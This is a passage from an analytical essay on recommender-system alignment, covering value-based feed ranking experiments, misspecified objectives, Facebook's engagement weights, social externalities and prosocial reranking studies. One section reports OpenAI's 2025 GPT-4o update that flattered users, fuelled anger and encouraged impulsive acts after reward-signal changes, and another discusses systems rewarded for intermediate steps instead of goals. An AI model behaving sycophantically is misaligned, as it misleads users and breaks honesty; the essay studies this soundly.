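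The experiment also found that pleasure and novelty were by far the most common values in X's feed. This is compatible with the finding that X promotes rules and tradition, because the feed also depends on what people post. It can be full of jokes, for example, because most posts are jokes. The study by Epstein and colleagues is a better guide to what the ranking does, because it compared the posts X promoted with the ones it could have promoted from the same accounts. It found only a modest push towards the group of values that contains pleasure and novelty, which gives limited support to the view that engagement ranking mainly serves enjoyment and stimulation.

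Neither experiment tested whether people liked their value-ranked feeds or would keep using them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) did ask people which feed they preferred, after interviewing them about what they wanted to see. They chose the interview-built feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, with the rest undecided. When people specified what they wanted by hand in a structured form, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether asking users what they want helps may depend on how well the system asks.

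### Values in life and values in a feed

Schwartz's questionnaire measures what matters to people in life, which may differ from what they want from an app. Someone who puts equality first may open X to read about football. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people's slider settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average.

Interviews with thirteen other people, who talked through their choices as they moved the sliders, help explain why. One of them valued nature but turned that slider down, because people on Twitter "are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Another turned achievement up, hoping to find posts about AI. A researcher who compared these settings with the questionnaire would count both as departures from the person's values, though both people chose them deliberately.

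Stated values are therefore proxies too. The questionnaire stands in for what a user wants from her feed, and what she says she wants stands in for what she would choose after careful thought, or for what would be good for her. Either proxy can be inaccurate, partly because people like to give answers that make them look good.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves, to reduce the temptation to show off. The participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, balanced these against what the person would find entertaining, and judged the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. Choosing for someone else probably does reduce that temptation, but it may introduce a different bias, since people often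 pick healthier food for a guest than for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one.

A deeper difficulty is that behaviour that looks like a lapse may express the person's values. Suppose a man who cares about equality sees a post defending a discriminatory law and spends ten minutes arguing with it. Under Epstein and colleagues' method, he has replied to a post that conflicts with his values, but he would say he was standing up for them. He differs from the impulsive viewer in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who watches one more video without deciding to.

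Even so, he may not want ten more such posts tomorrow. Milli and colleagues' participants were on average less keen on the political tweets the algorithm picked. Whether he wants to see such posts is closer to what a platform needs to know than his reply or his general commitment to equality. A platform that wanted to respect his values might do best to ask him after the argument whether he was glad to have seen the post.

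### The echo chamber problem

A feed that gave people only what they asked for might cut them off from everyone who disagrees with them. Milli and colleagues tested this by building each participant a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of about twenty they had rated. The new feeds contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

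Twitter's algorithm had done the opposite, raising the other side's share of political tweets from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%, according to the earlier version. The engagement feed showed people more of their opponents' tweets, often the angriest ones. The feed based on what users said they wanted filtered out opponents' tweets but still showed tweets insulting them.

This may exaggerate the danger, because Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. One person who tried Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders said they would like to see the other side without having it presented "in such a monstrous way". Epstein, who called the prospect of value echo chambers "very scary and dark" in his interview with 404 Media, guessed that many people care about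 seeing a variety of views, although this isn't one of the nineteen values. He said he had no data for this, but Kim and colleagues' study provides a little evidence, since the young adults in it put diversity high on their list.

Researchers have suggested several ways to keep such a feed open. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose limiting how far a user can push any one value from the population norm, or adding posts that appeal to people on both sides. Milli and colleagues tried something simpler. Their participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent for each tweet, so many tweets were tied. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, instead of at random, the feed matched people's stated wishes equally well, contained much less hostility and no longer shut out the other side. Because participants had rated the tied tweets the same, the preference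 for the less hostile ones came from the researchers.

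## Whether the platform's objective is a misspecified goal

None of the studies of X found any sign that its staff wanted a feed that ran against its users' values. Researchers in AI safety have a ready diagnosis for results that nobody wanted, which is that the designers gave the system a misspecified goal. A *misspecified goal* is an objective that departs from what the system's principal wants, so that pursuing it hard brings unwanted results. The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf the system is supposed to act. For a platform, the argument goes like this:

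1. The platform's system optimises an objective, O.
2. Its principal wants something else, G.
3. O and G go together at first but part when the system optimises O strongly.
4. So O is a misspecified goal.

Step 3 is Goodhart's law again, as in the earlier example of the site that filled its ten slots with clickbait. Step 2 is harder to defend, because people who make the argument have different principals in mind.

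In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon made an early version of the argument to effective altruists, who look for the most efficient ways of doing good. They wrote that the big platforms optimise quantities that are easy to measure but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Their G is what users would want with more information and more time to think. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that both men worked on, widens G to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. Those goals can conflict, so an objective that fits one may have to miss another.

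Lerman (2026) gives the most recent version in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. She defines *functional misalignment* as a systematic mismatch between what the systems optimise, which she takes to be accurate prediction of behaviour, and the human goals the predictions are supposed to serve. People's quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike than their considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from those reactions. Nobody has to intend the results, because in her words "systems perform as designed".

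The mismatch probably isn't in the predictions. X's model could predict angry replies perfectly, and those predictions would do no harm if replies had no weight. Lerman's definition also assumes that someone intended the predictions to serve users' goals. If a company intended them to sell advertising, and they do, there is no mismatch.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that designers leave things out of objectives for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts. People writing a contract can't foresee everything, and trying to do so takes time and money. They care about some things that no court could verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later.

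Each of these reasons has a counterpart in a ranking formula. Designers may not foresee which posts will attract the most replies. Surveys are expensive and annoy users. Nobody can measure a feed's effect on trust in elections well enough to put it into a score. X keeps its weights as settings that staff can change on the live system, which suggests that they expect to do so.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, calling a feed's objective misspecified is a fairly mild criticism, and the degree of misspecification and the company's response to it matter more.

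Human workers cope with incomplete contracts better than software does. Suppose a woman earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad. Lawyers would say her contract contains an implied term. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breakages will ignore the vase, and a ranking model will likewise sacrifice anything outside its score unless someone adds a rule to protect it.

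Economists have also studied jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. A garage that pays its mechanics for each repair encourages them to find repairs that customers don't need. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test results, because a teacher with a bonus at stake will neglect whatever the tests leave out. By the same reasoning, a platform that can count comments but not friendships may do best to give comments a low weight, even if comments are its best evidence of friendship.

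### What happens to the part left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In their model, the principal always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The objective omits at least one attribute, and the system keeps changing the world until it can't increase the objective any further.

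If this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. Its score would then rise, so the process could not have settled.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on the principal. Let *q* be how much people talk to each other on a platform and *w* be how well they feel. Suppose the two compete for ten units of attention, so *q* + *w* = 10. The principal's utility is √*q* + √*w*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, but the objective includes only *q*.

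| *q* (counted) | *w* (omitted) | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

From *q* = 2 to *q* = 5 the objective and the principal's utility rise together, and anyone who checked then would report that the objective was working. By *q* = 8 that gain in utility is gone. The step from *q* = 9 to *q* = 10 alone lowers the principal's utility by 0.84, more than three times the gain from *q* = 2 to *q* = 5.

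Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result in their main theorem. Under certain conditions, the system eventually pushes the principal's utility below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The invented case illustrates the decline but not its possible extent, because *w* cannot fall below zero and utility therefore cannot fall below 3.16. Real well-being may be able to fall far below zero, as a bank balance can.

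Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and quality in the objective, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

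Real feeds only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. A feed can reorder the posts people have written but can't write worse ones, although authors who chase its rewards will write some. The model also lets the system trade one attribute for another freely. On a real platform, miserable users may leave, so an objective that counts return visits protects some of their well-being even though it doesn't measure it. Platforms also change their objectives over time.

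That last difference matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who keeps updating the objective can avoid the loss. At each stage she should count whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use, let the system improve them a little, and then reassess. In the invented case, another unit of *q* is worth twice as much as another unit of *w* at the start, so she should count only *q*. At *q* = 5 the two are worth the same, and she should stop. If the platform had started at *q* = 8, she should have counted only *w*.

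This designer cares equally about conversation and well-being in both cases. Someone who inferred her values from her objective would conclude in one case that she cared only about conversation, and in the other that she cared only about well-being.

The guarantee assumes that the system lowers attributes omitted from its objective only when doing so raises the ones included. The guarantee also fails if the system changes the world faster than people can correct its objective, and correcting a large platform's formula can take years.

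### Systems that don't plan

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that work on recommenders has much to do with aligning AI. He thinks the core of the alignment problem is that an AI system acts deliberately and plans in situations its designers never saw, which recommenders don't do.

Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning. He thought these systems could produce complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective, and that they constantly face new situations because the world keeps changing. Shah asked how he knew, and said that most systems trained with reinforcement learning seemed to repeat what had worked in the past, except possibly a few very large game-playing systems such as AlphaZero.

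Shah seems closer to the truth about the feeds that outsiders can inspect. X's published formula scores one post at a time, and the recommenders known to have learned to steer users over many steps did so in simulations. But an objective can be misspecified even if the system doesn't plan. In the case of *q* and *w*, a system that took any small step that raised *q* would reach 10 without looking ahead, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds whatever optimisation method the system uses. Russell's claim that feeds make their users more predictable does depend on planning, or on tests that have the same effect.

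The disagreement matters more for Vendrov and Nixon's practical proposal that fixing recommenders would teach researchers how to align far more capable systems. If recommenders only repeat what worked, some of the lessons may not apply to those systems.

Shah also found their evidence of harm thin, and in October 2021 Vendrov added a note to the essay accepting that it was weak and speculative. Shah worried, too, that people who try to improve a feed without a specific problem to solve could easily make it worse. For example, if they added a search box that understands plain language, users might use it to collect proof that the other side is terrible.

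### Misspecification or conflict of interest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the principal as "the user, system designer, or company" on whose behalf the system acts. Which of these is the principal matters a great deal for a feed but hardly at all for a robot vacuum cleaner, since the maker sells more vacuum cleaners if they clean their owners' floors.

If the principal is the firm, and the firm wants long-run profit, an engagement objective may be about as well specified as anyone could make it. If that objective keeps users up at night, their interests conflict with the firm's. Similarly, a man who pays too much for a house may resent the seller's estate agent without thinking that she misunderstood her instructions.

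If the principal is instead the user, the objective does depart from what she wants, but nobody wrote it for her. Calling it misspecified means only that it would be a bad objective for a system working on her behalf, just as the estate agent's instructions would be bad for the buyer. This is even more true if the principal is society, since a formula like X's counts only what the viewer does.

A critic can reply that platforms say they work for their users. YouTube told a court that it optimises for users' long-term satisfaction, and it seems fair to judge a company's objective by such statements. But if the objective fails users, the company may have made a mistake or said something untrue, and we can't tell which from the formula.

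But conflict of interest can't explain every bad result. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs that did well early rose up the list and so got more downloads. A song's quality, as judged by a separate control group, was a poor guide to its final popularity, and different songs won when the researchers repeated the experiment with the same set-up. MusicLab had no advertiser to please, but downloads were still a bad measure of quality once people could see the ranking.

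The two diagnoses call for different remedies. A firm whose objective misses its own goal wants to know, and better measurement will help. If the firm is in conflict with its users, a better survey may only measure what the firm has already decided to tolerate. The users would then need stronger competitors to the firm, regulation or some other way of paying for the service.

Vendrov and Nixon think misspecification is probably the main problem. They argue that companies haven't built recommenders that serve their users well, even though these would be valuable, because the research is hard and a firm that paid for it would have to share the benefits with everyone else. They expect companies to invest heavily once somebody shows that such systems are practical and profitable. They give about a 30% chance that their picture of the problem is wrong in a way that would badly undermine their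 analysis.

### Watching what the firm does next

One way to tell a mistake from a conflict of interest is to check whether the firm changes the objective once it sees the results. If the objective fails to capture the firm's own goal, the firm should want to change it, so if people at the firm understand what the objective does and keep it anyway, it probably serves the firm's goals well enough.

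Applying this revision test fairly requires knowing when the firm learned of the problem and what it expected a fix to cost. A firm that gives up revenue to fix a problem must care about it, but almost any firm would accept a free improvement. Outside pressure also complicates the test. Shah objects to critics of technology companies who treat every change as proof that they were right, because a company may change something if enough people shout at it, whether or not the problem was serious or the change helps.

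A slow response is also hard to read, since it may come from indifference or from an honest disagreement among the staff.

### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Stray and colleagues cite the change as a rare case of a platform adopting an explicit proxy for well-being. They note that Facebook had published nothing about the outcome, though leaked documents described it later in 2021.

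The documents show a second motive, as Hagey and Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared they might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee cited both motives in a training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" to users and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

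Facebook measured success in "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Comments were supposed to be a means to closer relationships, and rewarding a means for its own sake can go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a system that earns a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then spend a long time earning little. If the reward is 1,000 and the wait is about 100 steps, the system averages roughly 10 a step. If the designers also give it 50 for every step it spends at a useful stage along the way, it earns the most by staying at that stage and never reaching the goal. Facebook's thirty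 points for a comment could work similarly, because a quarrel that goes on for a hundred comments earns far more than a conversation that ends with two friends meeting for lunch.

The change worked as a business decision. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and in tests that August the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. According to one memo, users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

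In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula wasn't rewarding meaningful interaction. A BuzzFeed post that made fun of white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wasn't neutral, since his site had lost traffic, but Facebook's own researchers were hearing similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% after the change. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab reported that angry reactions dominated many pages, though it acknowledged that such content might have risen without Facebook's help.

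Facebook's staff proposed several repairs. One was to remove a boost for posts that were likely to draw comments or shares far down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company removed this boost for posts about politics and health, which reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, suggested doing the same more widely. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for its users' well-being, yet Zuckerberg would not accept a material drop in MSI for a change intended to make users better off.

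By the revision test, this part of the formula looks well specified for Facebook from 2020 on, at least outside politics and health. The company knew what the boost did and kept it because removing it might reduce engagement. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. By then its users were asking for less politics, and the company had faced heavy criticism over the US Capitol riot, so pressure may explain that revision just as well as conviction does.

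The test is harder to apply to the original decision. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), Eli Pariser, who had discussed polarisation with Facebook officials, described a "really sincere" period of soul-searching at the company after 2016. He said this began to change after March 2018, when Facebook got into trouble over the data firm Cambridge Analytica. If he is right, the formula may have been a sincere but mistaken attempt to serve users in January 2018 and become a conflict of interest two years later, even though much of it had not changed.

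### The weight of an angry reaction

The documents are even more detailed about one number, the weight on the angry-face emoji. Merrill and Oremus traced it for The Washington Post in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021):

| Date | What happened at Facebook | Angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All reaction emoji start at the same weight. An employee warns that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. | 5 |
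| 2018 | Facebook makes a first cut to all the reactions. | 4 |
| 2019 | Data scientists find angry reactions disproportionately common on misinformation and toxic posts. Managers reject proposals to lower the weight. | 4 |
| 2020 | Research finds that users dislike getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cuts all the reactions again. | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | Facebook stops counting angry reactions and raises "love" and "sad" to 2. | 0 |

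After the last change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Facebook had therefore kept a weight for years that harmed users and, as far as anyone could tell, did not benefit the company. This is good evidence that the formula was misspecified.

Arithmetic suggests why Facebook gave up so little by making the fix. According to a document from 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that most coverage had ignored "love", which had the same extra weight and was used about 25 times as often. That is a fair objection to the idea that Facebook had built its formula around rage. But an average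 over all posts doesn't show much about political posts, where angry reactions were concentrated.

The revision is also limited evidence because Facebook lost nothing by making it. Facebook was willing to stop promoting some harmful posts under that condition, and most companies would do the same.

The delay came about because Facebook decided not to treat some reactions, and so some emotions, differently from others. A staff member wrote that in this decision "the voice of caution won out." Others at Facebook had called anger a core human emotion and pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might need it. So the equal weights, which look like indifference, seem to have partly expressed a belief that a company shouldn't rank its users' feelings. In this case, the values designers held did affect the formula, by helping to keep a harmful weight in place.

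Some failures served nobody's values or interests. Facebook demoted bad posts by halving their scores, which was enough for an average post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI had a similar problem with weights in 2025. In the last stage of training, its model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. That April, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its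 main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

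This is a clearer case of misspecification than anything in Facebook's documents, because OpenAI had put its goal in writing before the objective departed from it. As Fortune noted at the time, OpenAI had already written in its published description of how its models should behave that they should not be sycophantic. OpenAI then withdrew an update that its own tests had shown people liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

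The quick reversal doesn't prove that the company had good values. Users had been complaining in public, and a chatbot that irritates people is bad for business, so a company that cared only about revenue might have acted just as fast. The case also shows that asking users isn't enough, since thumbs-up ratings rewarded the wrong answers even though they are explicit judgements, unlike clicks.

### The firm's own long run

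The revision test assumes that a firm knows its own interests. Perhaps Facebook kept boosting long chains of reshares because it underestimated how many users this would eventually drive away. In that case the objective was misspecified even by the standard of Facebook's own interests, and the apparent conflict of interest was only short-sightedness.

Facebook's experiments with extra notifications and with dropping its quality rules are some evidence that the platform's objective is misspecified, because both gained engagement at first and lost it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already noted in 2018 Facebook's acknowledgement that chasing clicks might damage long-term engagement.

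They suggest a remedy from economics. An owner who can't write a complete contract for a manager can sometimes sell her the business. She then keeps the profits, so she has a reason to care about everything that affects them. "Selling" Facebook to its news feed algorithm would mean rewarding the algorithm for everything that users, advertisers and others, "and hence Facebook", care about.

That "hence" depends on substantial assumptions. A firm cares what its users want to the extent that this affects whether they stay, what they spend or what the law allows. A perfectly informed, endlessly patient Facebook would have stopped sending the extra notifications, but it might still have kept a feed that people disliked if they tolerated it because their friends were there.

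Facebook's own figures from 2018 suggest that this can happen. Many users said their feeds had got worse that summer, while the number of people using the site each day mostly went up. A few months is too short to rule out a later loss, but the company had no obvious commercial reason to act on the complaints.

In some businesses, the interests of the firm and the user differ even in the long run. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates people who either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and who look for a new contact only when the current one is a cheat. A recommender that always suggested cheats got the most use, while one that suggested cooperators gradually became unnecessary. Recommenders trained to maximise use usually left the simulated society worse off than ones trained to promote cooperation. The model is very simple, and although dating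 sites sometimes lose users by satisfying them, most feeds don't.

Subscriptions might bring a platform's interests closer to its users'. A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay argued that the company earns money from subscriptions, not viewing, and so ought to serve people about as well as their own spending does. The engineer also asked what Netflix should conclude if it recommended what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled.

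OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear even without the April update. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Bringing it back served the firm and gave paying customers a product they knew well and had asked for. Their willingness to pay doesn't show whether it was good for them.

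## Costs to society and attempts to count them

A platform with none of Facebook's problems could still leave everybody worse off, because what one person sees can affect other people. This could happen even if the platform knew what each user would want after careful thought, had no commercial reason to offer anything else, and showed each person the posts that were best for her.

Economists call an effect like this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in making it. The usual example is smoke from a factory. Suppose a feed has 1,000 users in one town and can show them a funny but misleading video about the officials who count the town's votes. Watching it is worth 5 to each user, but each viewing slightly damages the town's trust in its elections, which harms every resident by 0.01. A user who watches the video gains 5 and loses only 0.01 from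 her own viewing, whatever her neighbours see. A feed that served each user perfectly would therefore show it to all of them. Once all 1,000 have watched it, each has gained 5 from the video and lost 10 from the damage to trust.

Nobody has misjudged what users want here. A survey asking users whether they were glad to have seen the video wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be right to say yes. A randomised test wouldn't reveal it either, because such tests don't detect harm that both groups share. To find the problem, the platform would have to add up the effects of each viewing on everyone, which come to a benefit of 5 and a harm of 10.

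Even a sum over all its users could mislead the platform, because it leaves out people who don't use the app. If every resident lost only 0.004 from each viewing, each user would have a net gain of 1, while a neighbour who had never opened the app would lose 4. With more than 250 such neighbours, the town as a whole would lose.

### Students who would pay to lose an app they use

Nobody has a reliable figure for lost trust in elections, but one experiment estimated the monetary cost of a different externality, being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers would later draw an offer at random and make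 it only to students who had asked for that amount or less, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

Other questions concerned a larger plan, in which all the participating students at a university would deactivate together. The researchers said they would carry it out wherever they recruited two-thirds of the students. The average answers were:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
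|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for quitting if the researchers also paid others to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would *pay* for all participants, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and nonusers | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit with her. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

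Their definitions show how both answers can be sensible. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a student's utility from using the app when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) her utility from going without it. Set her utility at zero if nobody uses it. Since the app is free:

value of using the app = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of the app's existence = *u*(1, *X*)

The two are equal if other people's use of the app does not affect someone who goes without it, as Bursztyn and colleagues say most earlier research assumed. With the TikTok averages, the first is 55 and the second is −24, so *u*(0, *X*) is −79. If a campus-wide break is equivalent to the app not existing, the average user is $24 worse off because TikTok exists, but she keeps using it because she would be $79 worse off as the only person without it.

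Users' explanations mostly fit this account. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. Students did not want to get rid of map apps, which people mostly use alone.

The evidence of a trap is fairly good for TikTok and weaker for Instagram, where only 46% of users placed a negative value on the app's existence. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have disliked the apps more than other students did. The answers also depended on the question. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a month-long campus-wide break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, which is a much bigger change.

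The experiment weakens the case for treating return visits as evidence of users' welfare. A student in the trap opens the app every day by her own choice, and a company that optimises for retention would count her as a success. But the experiment studied whole apps, so it doesn't show that a different ranking would free anyone from the trap. Bursztyn and colleagues add that companies can profit by making it worse to go without their product. Their example is the iPhone's green message bubbles, which mark out people with Android phones.

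Trials that pay scattered individuals to quit social media can also miss these harms. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes a hypothetical participant, Alice, whose friends keep browsing social media while they spend time with her and rarely meet offline. Quitting alone may do her little good, even if she would benefit a lot if they all quit.

### What creators learn from a ranking

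Ranking also influences what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, argues that debates about whether feeds change their readers' beliefs leave out this effect. Ranking gives some messages more attention than others, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes.

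Suppose half the posts on a site are angry, and angry posts reach twice as many people as calm ones. If people write each kind in proportion to its total reach the month before, the angry share rises to 67% after one month, 80% after two and 89% after three. Someone who then switches to a chronological feed will still see mostly angry posts. A researcher who compares her with people on the ranked feed may find little difference and conclude that the ranking hardly matters. Clementson argues that this is how mixed findings about short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the whole system.

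How strongly real posters respond is less certain. The Polish party that became more negative after Facebook's 2018 change is one example, but the figures were its own team's estimate. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky in which eight weeks on an engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted. This is weak evidence against Clementson because the researchers changed what participants saw, not how far their posts spread.

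### Turning hostility into a score

To account for costs like these, a platform needs a score for each post. Bernstein and colleagues propose having a language model assign the scores, following instructions adapted from social scientists' surveys, once engineers have checked its ratings against people's.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*, tested this approach on hostility between American political parties. They used eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as bad for democracy:

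- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish for social distance from the other side
- biased judgements of politicised facts

A language model gave each political post a point for every attitude it expressed, and the researchers treated posts with four or more points as hostile. A post that only insulted the other party would score 1 and stay where it was, while one that also urged the government to ignore a court, cheered a beating and rejected all cooperation would score 4.

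The 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feeds as they loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's permission. Everyone saw X's ranking for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added about eleven a day for another. Each group's controls kept X's ranking. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second.

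Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, so the true effects could be very small or about twice as large as these estimates. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the theory predicts, which makes a chance result less likely. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of change in American polarisation. Nobody knows how long the effects last, and the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that they might fade or build up over time.

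*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that found a smaller effect. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which the extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some of the rankings promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100. Participants felt warmer towards the other side but also cooler towards their own, which some people would not consider an improvement. The rankings did not significantly affect support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or well-being.

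### A library of 78 values

A feed could take into account many things besides partisan hostility. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension for X that lets users promote or demote 78 values, including wisdom, humour and equality. The researchers collected 145 values from six published lists, removed those that a model couldn't reliably find in a single post, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each value the user has chosen, and the extension orders posts by a weighted sum of the ratings, much as in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment with sliders. The model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a value was present.

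Kolluri and colleagues had 257 people try the extension, some with all 78 values and others with only one of the six lists. People with a shorter list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. The researchers suggest that the second group found more specific values they preferred, such as compassion and tolerance. If so, both groups may have cared about equality to the same degree, and the weights depended partly on which values were offered.

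The library leaves out some values that matter a great deal to society. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop diversity of content, for example, because a single post can't be diverse. Similarly, a thousand posts that each seem harmless might together cause a town to lose trust in elections, and a system that rates one post at a time, like Alexandria or Piccardi and colleagues' score, could miss the pattern.

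Letting users choose the weights doesn't remove externalities either. Everyone in the invented town could turn up the weight on humour, be shown the video about the vote counters and be individually better off for it.

### Values that somebody wrote in on purpose

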